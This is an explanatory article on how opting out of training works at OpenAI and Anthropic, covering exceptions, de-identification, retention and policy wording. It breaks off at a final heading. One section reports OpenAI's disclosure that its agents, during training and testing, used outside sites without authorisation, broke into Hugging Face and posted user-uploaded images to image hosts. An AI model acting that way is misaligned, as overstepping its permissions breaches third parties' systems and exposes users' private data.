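# Whether opting out of AI training changes what chatbots learn

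## How a chat can reach a model, and what an opt-out could change

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model learns to do this in training, when software feeds it enormous quantities of text and, as it goes, slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Most of that text comes from the public web, but some comes from people who use the chatbot. Most companies that run consumer chatbots reserve the right to train on users' conversations, and most let users refuse, or opt out, through a switch in the settings or a request form.

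ChatGPT's opt-out switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". Whether turning it off changes the next model depends on what happens to a conversation between when a person types it and when the company releases that model, and the switch acts at only one point in that process.

### From a conversation to a released model

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT for help with a letter to a landlord about mould. The tenant gives the address, mentions a child's asthma, uploads a photo of the wall, and asks for a firmer letter after reading the first draft.

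OpenAI's servers log the tenant's exchange with the model. OpenAI says it may use prompts, responses, images and files to improve its models. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, describes much of what can happen next. OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, so the description rests largely on what the company told them, including that account names, contact details and IP addresses stay out of training.

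The opt-out acts at the next step, eligibility. Eligible data are the conversations that a provider's own rules allow it to train on, whether or not it ever does. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company excludes business accounts by default, Temporary Chats (which stay out of the user's history), and new conversations from anyone who has opted out. But a user who rates an answer with a thumbs up or down makes the whole conversation eligible again (the feedback exception). If the tenant had opted out but clicked thumbs down on the polite draft, OpenAI could still have trained on the address and the mention of asthma. There can also be an exception for safety review. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for the team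 that enforces its rules.

Developers then sample the eligible conversations and may leave most of them out of training. OpenAI told the regulators that it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, on only a small subset of the user interactions it had collected. The setting made no difference for conversations outside that subset, because no model learned from them.

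The company tries to de-identify the conversations it picks by removing whatever identifies the user. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI unlinked chats from accounts, ran them through another firm's filter and told its human trainers to leave out anything personal. The regulators found that the filter caught only part of what Canadian law counts as personal information and could miss opinions, for example. OpenAI has since built its own tool, which in the company's own tests found 25% more identifiers than the old filter and produced over 96% fewer false alarms. The tenant's name would probably be removed, but the mould and the asthma might well stay in the text, no longer linked to a family.

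De-identification can also prevent users from having their chats erased. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the user's account.

People may then work on the text. OpenAI's trainers, some of them contractors, write ideal answers to prompts and rank several of the model's answers from best to worst. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, which OpenAI told the regulators generally consists of web pages and licensed material. Chats were used in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. A conversation can serve there as an example to imitate, or trainers can rank the model's answers to its prompt. The rankings feed a reward signal, a score used in training to steer a model toward some answers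 over others. If trainers keep ranking the firmer letter above the polite one, the next model will write firmer letters.

A chat can also help train a misuse classifier, a separate model that flags forbidden or dangerous requests. This training changes what the company's monitoring catches, but not the chatbot's own weights.

An opt-out changes what goes into future training runs, but it cannot change the model a user is chatting with today, because the company finished training that model and froze its weights before releasing it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that after an opt-out, the user's data remain in models the company has already trained and in training runs it has already started, but that it leaves stored chats out of later runs.

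Old models eventually go out of service. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and told the Canadian regulators that it did not build its current models on top of them, so whatever those two retained from anyone's conversations has mostly gone with them. A faint influence could in principle still pass to a successor, because OpenAI uses its models to generate some of its training material, as *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains.

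*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes shortening the training cycle by having a deployed model update continually from its users' conversations, although its experiments used a fixed set of training data. Under such a system, an opt-out would take effect much sooner, but it would not undo updates already made.

### What looks like training and is not

Three weeks later the tenant opens ChatGPT to plan a birthday party, and it asks whether the landlord ever dealt with the mould. This reminder is far more likely to come from the memory feature than from training. Memory keeps information from earlier chats and supplies relevant pieces to the model along with the tenant's new message, without changing the model's weights, which are the same for every user.

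OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources for personalized answers. Memory and training have separate settings, so if a user opts out of training and still gets answers tailored to old conversations, that doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the opt-out. When the training setting is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as on chats. To check where a personal detail came from, a user can ask again in a Temporary Chat with personalization turned off. If the detail doesn't appear, it probably came from memory.

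Retention, meaning how long a provider stores a conversation, is separate from training. OpenAI may keep a Temporary Chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons but never train on it. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), however, the company stores chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. Opting out can therefore benefit a Claude user by shortening storage, even if it never changes a model.

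OpenAI says authorized staff or contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out removes only the last reason.

OpenAI, which began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, uses chats to choose ads without training the chatbot on them. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, separate systems choose the ads based on the current conversation and, if the user has personalized ads on, past chats and memory. The controls are in the ad settings. Turning personalization off still leaves ads that match the current conversation.

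Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy researchers have concentrated on what models memorize and neglected other harms. They reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection of chats, though this count doesn't measure how common each harm is. They usefully distinguish training leakage from cases where a transcript gets out through a breach or a court case and the model plays no part. A tenant who fears that the landlord's lawyer will one day read the chat has far more reason to care about retention than about training.

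### The same model with and without the data

The effect of an opt-out can be defined exactly by comparing two models, one trained on a person's data and the other trained identically but without those data. Any difference between them is the effect of the data, and so what a perfectly effective opt-out would have prevented. Nobody does this with a leading model for the sake of one user, because each training run is very expensive. Chance would also blur the result, since two runs on identical data usually produce slightly different models. The comparison is still one of the best ways to think about opt-outs, though the result depends on what one looks for.

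The tenant's address and asthma are details about a private individual. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that such information is unlikely to appear in an answer because it occurs so rarely in the training data. This is plausible, since a detail that appears only once does little to help a model predict other text. OpenAI also tells users that its models keep no copies of the text they train on, but the same help page says the company removes duplicate content to reduce the risk of repeating training data. That precaution makes sense only if models sometimes repeat it. Models do sometimes retain a particular example as opposed to a general pattern, which is called memorization. For most people's details the two models would probably be indistinguishable, but for a few people the difference could be serious.

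A company could limit that difference in advance through differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one example, or one person's data, can change the model. But this makes the model much less useful. OpenAI pointed the regulators to a model that Google had trained this way in 2025, which Google rated about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

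One person's chats might also affect a model's general behaviour, which is a separate question from whether the model retains a detail. For example, the tenant's preference for firm letters might lead the next model to write slightly firmer ones. One experiment gives a sense of scale. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with earlier OpenAI models. Their method learns from the user's next message, without ratings or human labels. The software shows the model that message ("make it firmer"), checks which words of its original answer now look more or less likely, and adjusts the weights in that direction.

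On a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the researchers' version of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from winning 49.3% of the time to 51.9%. Divided evenly among the conversations, that gain comes to about two ten-thousandths of a percentage point each. This estimate is crude, because a strange conversation may count for more than an ordinary one. But the researchers marked a change in their results only when it exceeded a tenth of a point, which by this estimate would take more than 500 conversations, so the effect of one tenant's taste in letters would be too small to register.

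That experiment measured the combined effect of many users, since it compared the same models before and after they learned from all 14,000 conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the judged comparison, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Two versions of Olmo, an American open model, barely changed on most tests. So users' conversations can change a model's general behaviour when there are enough of them, but the size of the change varies by model and the change isn't always an improvement. These models were small, and the conversations were the only new training data. A company that also pays trainers and generates synthetic examples could probably replace much of what it lost to a mass opt-out.

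The effect would depend on who opts out as well as how many. If a random tenth of users opt out, the rest supply much the same patterns, but if nearly all nurses or speakers of a small language do, the model may lose something that no one else's chats contain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also say that companies typically discard conversations like these because they lack good methods for learning from them. OpenAI, however, says that ChatGPT improves by further training on the conversations people have with it. Both can be true if companies use a small, heavily processed sample and leave the rest. If methods that learn from raw conversations catch on, companies would have reason to use many more conversations, and an opt-out would then keep more out of training than it does now.

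### Routes the switch does not cover

An opt-out applies to one account, but other people can enter information about the account holder from their own accounts. If a landlord pastes a tenant's letter into a chatbot and asks for a reply, the landlord's setting determines whether the company may train on the letter. The tenant has no say and will probably never know.

The web is the larger route. The Canadian regulators concluded that the pretraining data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 must have included medical and financial details, political and religious beliefs and information about children, and that other people had posted some of it. OpenAI now runs its masking tool over web data too, which should reduce how much information about private individuals reaches its models this way. The training switch doesn't affect this route. Someone who objects to what a model produces about them has to make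 a separate request, which OpenAI considers case by case.

A chatbot can also find personal information by searching the web during a conversation. Mireshghallah and Li describe how ChatGPT's research mode found the name of someone's cat, the kind of fact people use to recover passwords, in a comment hidden in a web page's code. This didn't require training on the owner's chats, so opting out could not have prevented it.

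### When an opt-out makes a difference

Opting out of training, whether by one person or by many, changes the next model only if all of the following are true.

1. The company trains on chats, and would have picked these ones. Eligibility alone changes nothing.
2. The company's systems obey the setting, all the way from the settings page to the files the training software reads.
3. No exception lets the conversation back in. A rating or a safety flag can be enough, and a training run that began before the opt-out keeps what it has.
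4. The data would have left a trace in the finished model. For one person's details this is uncertain, for one person's influence on general behaviour it is very unlikely, and for a large group acting together it is quite likely.
5. No other route carries the same information, whether that is the web, someone else's account or thousands of other users with the same preferences.

If the first, fourth or fifth condition fails, a company can honour every opt-out and still release the same model it would have released without them. For the same reasons, it could ignore every opt-out and leave almost no sign of this in anything its users see.

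## ChatGPT's training switch and the 53 leaked images

Users can see ChatGPT's training switch but not what OpenAI's software does with it, so nearly everything outsiders know about its effect comes from the company's own pages. They learned a little more in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had leaked ChatGPT users' pictures by posting them on image-hosting websites. Its account of whose pictures they were depended on the switch.

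### What the switch covers

The switch is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A signed-in user's setting applies on the web and in the phone apps. Someone using ChatGPT without an account can also turn the switch off, but only for that browser. Parents can control it for a teenager's linked account.

OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its API (which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products), unless the customer opts in. If a letting agent pastes a tenancy dispute into an employer's ChatGPT workspace, that chat is excluded from training unless an administrator has opted in. If the tenant asks about the same dispute from a personal account, the chat is included unless they have opted out.

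When a user turns the switch off, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations but makes no such promise about older ones. Taken literally, this means that a person who opts out after two years of using ChatGPT leaves two years of chats eligible for training. Anthropic's rule also keeps stored chats out of later training runs. ChatGPT users can get part of this protection by deleting old chats, but deletion doesn't affect copies that OpenAI has already de-identified. Archiving a chat doesn't change its eligibility. OpenAI's help pages also leave open whether a conversation that began before the opt-out and continues after it counts as new.

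A Temporary Chat stays out of training, but if the user later saves it, it becomes a regular chat and the main setting applies to it.

OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced the first training control inside ChatGPT in 2023. Users who opted out with it also had to give up the record of those conversations in the sidebar. OpenAI has since separated the two settings, so users can now refuse training and keep their history. It also renamed the control from "Chat History & Training" to "Improve the model for everyone", as BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* noted. The new name describes a benefit to other people and omits the word "training", which may well make users less inclined to turn the control off. BGR's writer, who kept it off, wanted a finer control that would let users share some chats and hold back others.

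### Exceptions and separate settings

Turning the switch off doesn't settle the matter for everything a person does with an OpenAI account.

| Content from a personal account | OpenAI's rule when the main switch is off |
|---|---|
| New chats, archived or not | No training |
| A chat in which the user rates an answer | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Tasks given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No training |
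| Additional context from Codex environments | A separate Codex setting decides |
| Voice mode | A separate control decides |
| Daybreak sessions, for approved users doing sensitive work | OpenAI may train on them anyway |
| Conversations with customer support | No training |

Ordinary users are most likely to run into the second row, the feedback exception. Suppose someone who has opted out pastes in a set of blood test results, asks about them, then asks for a low-salt recipe and gives it a thumbs up. OpenAI may now train on the blood test results. Such a rule has a practical purpose, since a rating means little without the text it refers to, and earlier messages often explain why an answer was good or bad. Rating is also optional. But the user has already opted out, and a thumbs up on a recipe is a weak sign that they have changed their mind about their medical records. OpenAI could limit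 the exception to the rated answer and the question before it, which would lose some context but keep much more of the conversation out of training.

OpenAI hasn't always described this exception clearly. An overview of its privacy practices from August (OpenAI, 2025) listed human feedback from users "whose data control settings allow model improvements", which a reader could fairly take to mean that ratings from anyone else weren't included. The 13 March 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance* explained how to opt out but didn't mention ratings. The current version includes the rule about feedback. This doesn't prove that the rule itself changed, but a careful user who read the March page, opted out and kept rating answers had no warning there of the exception.

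The Codex setting matters to fewer people but can involve far more material. Codex works inside an environment, a workspace that holds a software project's files and the tools needed to run them. A programmer's request to fix a bug may be a single line, while the environment may contain the whole project, sometimes with customer records or passwords left in a configuration file. The "Include environments" setting determines whether OpenAI may train on additional context from that workspace. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor an opt-out request through OpenAI's privacy portal changes this setting.

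OpenAI's two ways of opting out haven't always covered the same products either. Under the March 2026 rules, a request through the portal also covered Sora, the company's video app, but the switch in ChatGPT didn't.

The clearest override of the training setting applies to Daybreak, one of OpenAI's "Trusted Access" programs. To strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions to improve models even if the user has opted out. The user's choice still applies outside those sessions.

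### What OpenAI removes before training

OpenAI unlinks conversations from accounts and masks personal information in them before training, but its *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* says only that the company works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible".

The masking tool is Privacy Filter, and OpenAI has released a version that anyone can download and test. It began as a small language model, and OpenAI then replaced its output stage so that it labels existing text instead of writing more. The model reads a passage of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each token, estimates how likely it is to belong to each of eight categories:

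- names of private people
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web or IP addresses
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets such as passwords

The labels also mark whether a token begins, continues or ends an item, or forms one by itself. A final step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, which makes the filter less likely to mask only half a surname. Other software can then replace each item with a placeholder.

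OpenAI tested the released version on a public collection of artificial text containing personal details, after correcting what it considered errors in the collection's labels. The filter found 98.08% of the personal information (its recall), and 96.79% of what it flagged really was personal (its precision). Those are good results, but the filter still missed about one item in fifty. If every item were equally likely to be missed, independently of the others, a chat with ten identifiers would keep at least one about 18% of the time. That assumption is crude, because misses probably cluster in unusual text, but with chats from hundreds of millions of users, even a low miss rate leaves many identifiers in place.

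Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of text. On one set of specialised material, the filter scored only 54% on a measure that combines precision and recall, then 96% after OpenAI trained it further on a few examples. The company uses a further-trained version in its own work, so its results on real chats could be better than the published ones, or worse if the chats are messier than the test material. In the model card, a technical description of the filter's design and weaknesses, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may miss uncommon names, regional naming customs and initials, and that it may do worse on text that isn't in English. People whose names are rare in the training data therefore get less protection. The filter also masks text it shouldn't. In OpenAI's own sample email, it blanks out a product's launch date, which identifies nobody.

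The operator can set the filter to mask more, which also removes more harmless text, or to mask less, which lets more identifiers through. A company that wants its training data to stay useful has some reason not to mask everything it could. OpenAI hasn't published which settings it uses for ChatGPT conversations.

Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave a lot of personal information in the text, because its eight categories cover ways of identifying a person, not facts about them. None covers illness, so the asthma in the tenant's letter would remain, along with any detail distinctive enough for a neighbour to recognise. OpenAI designed it this way. According to the model card, the filter often keeps context that isn't strongly tied to a person, and nobody should treat it as a guarantee of anonymity.

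The photo of the mouldy wall is harder to anonymise because Privacy Filter, as OpenAI released it, works on text. It can't blur a face, a school badge or the view from a window. OpenAI may have other tools for pictures, but the steps it has described publicly are removing account details, metadata (information stored with a file, which can include where and when a photo was taken), names and contact details. Those steps can separate a photo from the account that uploaded it without making the person in it any harder to recognise.

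### Evidence that OpenAI uses what people upload

Most of OpenAI's help pages say that it "may" train on users' content, and it does not necessarily use all eligible data. California law now requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states, without the "may", that the company develops its systems using public data, data from partners, and information "that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It adds that the data may include personal information, despite steps to reduce it, and that users can opt out.

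The summary is better evidence than a help page because OpenAI published it to comply with a statute, but it gives little detail. It lists users and paid trainers in the same phrase, without indicating how much data comes from each. It also doesn't break the data down by model or separate chats from uploaded files or ratings. A reader can conclude that what users provide goes into OpenAI's models in some form. Outsiders learned from the leak whether the company's research systems contained photographs uploaded to ChatGPT.

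### The 53 images

OpenAI announced the leak on 25 September 2026 in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a notice about its review of its agents' conduct. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. During training and testing, some of OpenAI's agents had used outside websites in ways the company hadn't authorised, in the worst case breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI began searching its records after that break-in came to light in July.

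The search found that agents had sent training and evaluation data out of OpenAI's research environment while using other companies' services. Most of the data had nothing to do with users. But in 53 instances "to date", according to the summary of the notice in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), an agent had posted user-provided images to an image-hosting site. The links were unlisted, so the pictures didn't appear in public listings, though anyone with a link could presumably open them. The agents did this before OpenAI added new safeguards to its research systems. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reported that the company didn't know at the time.

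Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that, according to OpenAI, the images came from accounts that let the company train on their data. OpenAI had removed the account details and run a version of Privacy Filter, and it said that it could no longer link the images to the accounts. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," the company said. It had persuaded the hosting providers to take down most of the images and was still working on the rest.

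OpenAI disclosed much less about the pictures themselves. It declined to tell Reuters whether they showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. It didn't name the hosting sites either, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*. The number of images is also uncertain. Oreskovic reported 53 images, but OpenAI referred to 53 instances in which agents posted images. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) noted that this might mean 53 pictures or 53 people who had each uploaded several.

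The count could also rise. OpenAI was reviewing its logs month by month, working backwards from the Hugging Face break-in, and expected the review to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had petabytes of agent activity to examine (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and hadn't moved as fast as it would have liked. Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI kept it tightly restricted and that company lawyers shaped it.

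### What the leak shows about the switch

The leak shows that OpenAI had copied some people's uploads into the systems where it trains and tests models, and that agents running there could reach them. The help pages and the California summary leave open whether the company does more than reserve the right to use uploads. OpenAI had no reason to invent such an embarrassing admission, so this part of its account is easy to believe.

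Its claim about the opt-out is harder to assess. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that the images were eligible for training because the users had not opted out. The Brussels Times wrote that the users had agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Mills's wording is more accurate, because the setting is on by default and leaving it on is very different from agreeing. Some users may have left it on deliberately, but others had probably never seen it.

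If OpenAI is right that its software checked each user's setting before copying anything into the research systems, then a picture uploaded after the user had turned the training switch off would not have been there for an agent to find.

No outsider has confirmed this, and OpenAI's de-identification makes that difficult. OpenAI says it can't link the images to accounts, so it can't now look up how each user had set the switch. Its statement must be based either on how the system is supposed to work or on a record of the user's setting that stayed with each image after de-identification. Press accounts of the disclosure don't mention such a record.

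Even if someone could check whether any of the 53 leaked images came from users who had opted out, the strength of the evidence would depend on how many users opt out. If the switch did nothing, OpenAI drew images from all consumer accounts alike, and one user in twenty had opted out, the chance that 53 images from 53 different people would all come from users who hadn't opted out would be 0.95^53, or about 7%. Finding no opted-out users among them would then be fairly good evidence that the switch worked. If only one user in a hundred had opted out, the chance would be about 59%, and the same finding would be very weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of users who opt out. Even a favourable result would cover only the leaked images, which presumably came from a far larger pool.

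OpenAI's rules allow the pool to include a photo from someone who had opted out but rated an answer in the same conversation, or who had uploaded the photo before opting out. "Had not opted out" would describe either person only loosely. OpenAI hasn't said whether the pool held any such images.

The leak also doesn't show whether any model memorized anything from the pictures. According to OpenAI, the agents had access to stored files, and a program can upload a picture to a website without having learned anything from it.

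It also doesn't show that every leaked image had been used to train a model. OpenAI referred to training and evaluation data together, and a company can use a picture only for testing, for example by asking a model to describe it and scoring the answer. This would expose the picture without changing any model's weights. The help pages describe the opt-out in terms of training and improving models and don't mention testing separately. Users would presumably expect an opt-out to cover both, and OpenAI could easily clarify whether it does.

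The switch may have mattered a great deal to the people whose pictures leaked, even if it made no difference to any model. Their photos ended up on a hosting site because OpenAI had put them in the pool. Users therefore have a reason to opt out regardless of what models learn. Each additional copy of a conversation that more people and programs can reach is another chance for it to leak. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company might not remove every personal detail and that the data might leak in the course of a model's work.

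OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and had found 53 instances, so the chance that any particular person's picture was among them was tiny. It has since added safeguards to its research systems. But the review was unfinished, and OpenAI found the uploads only because a much larger incident had prompted it to look.

News outlets responded with practical advice. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, told readers how to opt out on the main platforms, most of which train on consumer conversations by default. Opting out is sensible for anyone who would rather not take part, but it mainly protects what they upload afterwards. The advice came too late for the owners of the leaked images, and OpenAI could not notify them because it had separated the images from their accounts to protect their privacy.

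## Claude's change of default in 2025 and its safety-review exception

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train on Claude users' chats unless they agreed, with narrow exceptions. It then reversed that default, so users who don't want their chats used for training must now opt out. The opt-out switch works much like the one in OpenAI's ChatGPT and in some respects protects users better, but one exception is hard to avoid even for users who never rate an answer. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as possible misuse, the company may train on it even though the user has opted out. Anthropic has given several different descriptions of which models it may train on flagged conversations.

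### The old rule and the 2025 choice

In the version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that applied to British consumers from 1 May, Anthropic promised not to train on non-public material from users, with two exceptions. It could use feedback and chats that its systems had flagged for review by the trust and safety team, which enforces its rules. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also allowed training when a user had explicitly opted in.

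On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), a toggle labelled "You can help improve Claude" was on by default, so users who accepted the new terms without switching it off were included. The original deadline for choosing was 28 September, but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to make a choice to keep using Claude.

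*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out that put Anthropic alongside other major providers. Wheeler wrote it for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic describes the switch both ways. It writes on its help pages that it trains on chats if users "choose to allow" it, and in its terms that it trains on them "unless you opt out". The two phrases mean the same thing for someone who read the pop-up and left the toggle on, but only the terms are accurate for someone who clicked Accept without reading it.

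Anthropic said the data would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its misuse detectors more accurate. *Anthropic users face a new choice* reports that when TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, the company pointed to its announcement. Coding was probably a large part of the reason. A long session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records a programmer accepting or rejecting parts of the model's work and explaining what went wrong, and such records are hard to find on the public web.

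### Reopening an old conversation

The new rule applied only to "new or resumed" chats. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example had drafted the letter about mould with Claude in March 2025, mentioning the child's asthma, and then left the toggle on in October. The March conversation would stay out of training unless the tenant resumed it. If the tenant reopened it in December and asked for a shorter version, it would become a resumed chat and the new rule would apply.

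The whole conversation then appears to become eligible for training, including the March messages. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) defines the data the company may use as including the entire related conversation. As with a rated ChatGPT answer, the December reply would be of little use in training without the messages before it. But the tenant wrote about the asthma under a promise that Anthropic wouldn't train on it, and a one-line request nine months later undid that. Starting a new chat would have left the March conversation out, although anything the tenant pasted into the new chat would be eligible.

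The same rule applies to anyone who opts out and later opts back in. Chats from the opted-out period stay out of training unless the user reopens them.

### Five years or 30 days

The training choice also determines how long Anthropic stores a conversation, and the company offers no separate storage setting. A user who allows training but doesn't want a chat from 2026 stored until 2031 has to delete it or use incognito mode.

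Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep chats from users who allow training for up to five years, in de-identified form, in the systems that feed its training runs. The 30-day period on the same page is how long Anthropic takes to erase a chat from its servers after the user deletes it. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised users who declined training that its existing 30-day retention period would continue, and TechCrunch described the older practice as automatic deletion within 30 days. But the storage page gives no date when chats that an opted-out user hasn't deleted will disappear from their account, so a user who wants a chat gone is safer deleting it than waiting for it to expire.

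Deleting a chat does more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A deleted ChatGPT conversation can survive as a de-identified copy, whereas Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat and makes no exception for de-identified copies. To keep that promise, Anthropic must be able to find one person's chat in its training data after separating it from that person's user ID. So either some key still connects the two, or the company separates them late in the process. In its earlier privacy policy, Anthropic openly reserved the right to re-identify flagged chats in order to act against the user. A user who can still have a chat removed from the data therefore has less anonymity than "de-identified" suggests, though for most people being able to remove it is worth more than the lost anonymity.

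Anthropic doesn't say whether switching training off erases the copies it had planned to keep for five years.

The 2025 change also shortened how long Anthropic stores feedback. In 2024, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*, the company kept feedback for ten years. It now keeps it for five, whatever the training setting.

### What the setting covers

Claude's setting covers both chats and coding sessions, while OpenAI has a separate control for the workspaces that its coding agent uses. Programmers can therefore opt out of Claude's training with one switch, but leaving it on for ordinary chats also makes their code eligible for training.

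The type of account matters more than the type of work. Anthropic's 2025 terms don't cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including API access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. An engineer's personal training toggle has no effect when they use Claude Code through their employer's commercial account, but it determines whether Anthropic may train on the employer's code if they open the same files from a personal Pro account.

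Anthropic promises not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the training toggle is on. But the clause in its terms on flagged material does not exempt incognito chats, so a flagged one may fall under the safety-review exception.

Users can link Claude to other services, such as Google Drive, through connectors. According to its help page, Anthropic excludes "raw content" from these services from training but includes anything the user copies into the conversation. So a lease that the tenant has Claude open in Google Drive isn't eligible for training, but a repairs clause that the tenant pastes into the chat is. Claude's own summary of the lease is presumably eligible too, since it isn't raw content.

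The privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 permits more than this. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' terms, reproduces it beside the January version. The policy counts content that Claude retrieves from connected services as part of the user's inputs, and it lets Anthropic train on inputs unless the user has opted out. By that wording, the lease is eligible for training. Anthropic may well follow the narrower help page in practice, but it can change that page much more easily than the policy, because it gives users a month's notice of policy changes.

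### Two exceptions, described in several ways

Both old exceptions remained after the default changed. The feedback exception works much as it does at OpenAI, and it covers bug reports as well as ratings. Anthropic says it doesn't combine feedback with the user's other conversations.

The safety-review exception depends on Anthropic's classifiers, and the company has described its scope differently in different places.

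| Where Anthropic describes the exception | What it may do with flagged chats | Models it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's UK terms, May 2025 | Improve detection and enforcement | Models for the trust and safety team |
| Anthropic's earlier privacy policy | Improve detection and enforcement | Models for the trust and safety team; in another section, also "internal generative models" |
| Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), from October | "Model training", with detection, enforcement and safety research as purposes | None |
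| Privacy policy of July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas | "Model improvement", with the same purposes | None |
| Anthropic's help page, March 2026 | Improve detection and enforcement | Models for the Safeguards team |

The terms and the privacy policy carry the most legal weight and are also the broadest. In the current terms, Anthropic says it "will" train on opted-out users' material when that material is "flagged for safety review to improve our ability to detect harmful content", to enforce its policies or to advance its safety research. These purposes might limit the training, in which case Anthropic is allowed to train only models that serve them. Or they might only explain why the company reviews flagged chats, in which case it is allowed to train any model on those chats, including the next Claude.

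Anthropic probably means the first, narrower reading. Its page about changing the training setting refers to "internal trust and safety models", and the help page in the table also fits that reading. But even the narrower reading includes safety research, and Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company. Training Claude to resist manipulation is safety research by any ordinary definition, and it changes Claude.

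The 2025 terms therefore dropped the limit in the May terms that confined this training to models for a particular team. Users had little chance to notice. Anthropic's summary of the September 2025 changes to its privacy policy covers the new training choice, location data and five-year storage, but not the exception. Its summary of the July 2026 changes says without qualification that users can control whether Anthropic uses their conversations to improve its models.

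### What went into recent Claude models

Anthropic publishes a technical report, called a system card, with each major model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model released in June 2026, Anthropic describes the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It doesn't list users' chats separately, although they could fall under private datasets.

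The EU requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models there to summarise their training data on a standard form. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answers "Yes" to whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions. It says this data came from users who sent feedback and users who chose to allow training, and may include data from its own employees' use of unreleased models. The only type of user data it lists is text, so by its account, pictures that people uploaded to Claude didn't go into Opus 5, whereas OpenAI had put ChatGPT users' pictures into its research systems.

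The summary doesn't mention flagged chats. This is the best public evidence that Anthropic doesn't train Claude itself on them, because the form includes a direct question about user data and the company would run some legal risk by leaving out a source it had used. The evidence is still weak, since the form requires only a general description and the summary covers a single model. The company's older *Model Training Notice* suggests the opposite. It listed chats flagged for breaking the company's rules among Anthropic's sources of training data, alongside feedback and chats from users who had opted in, and attached no limit to the list.

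### The argument over the exception

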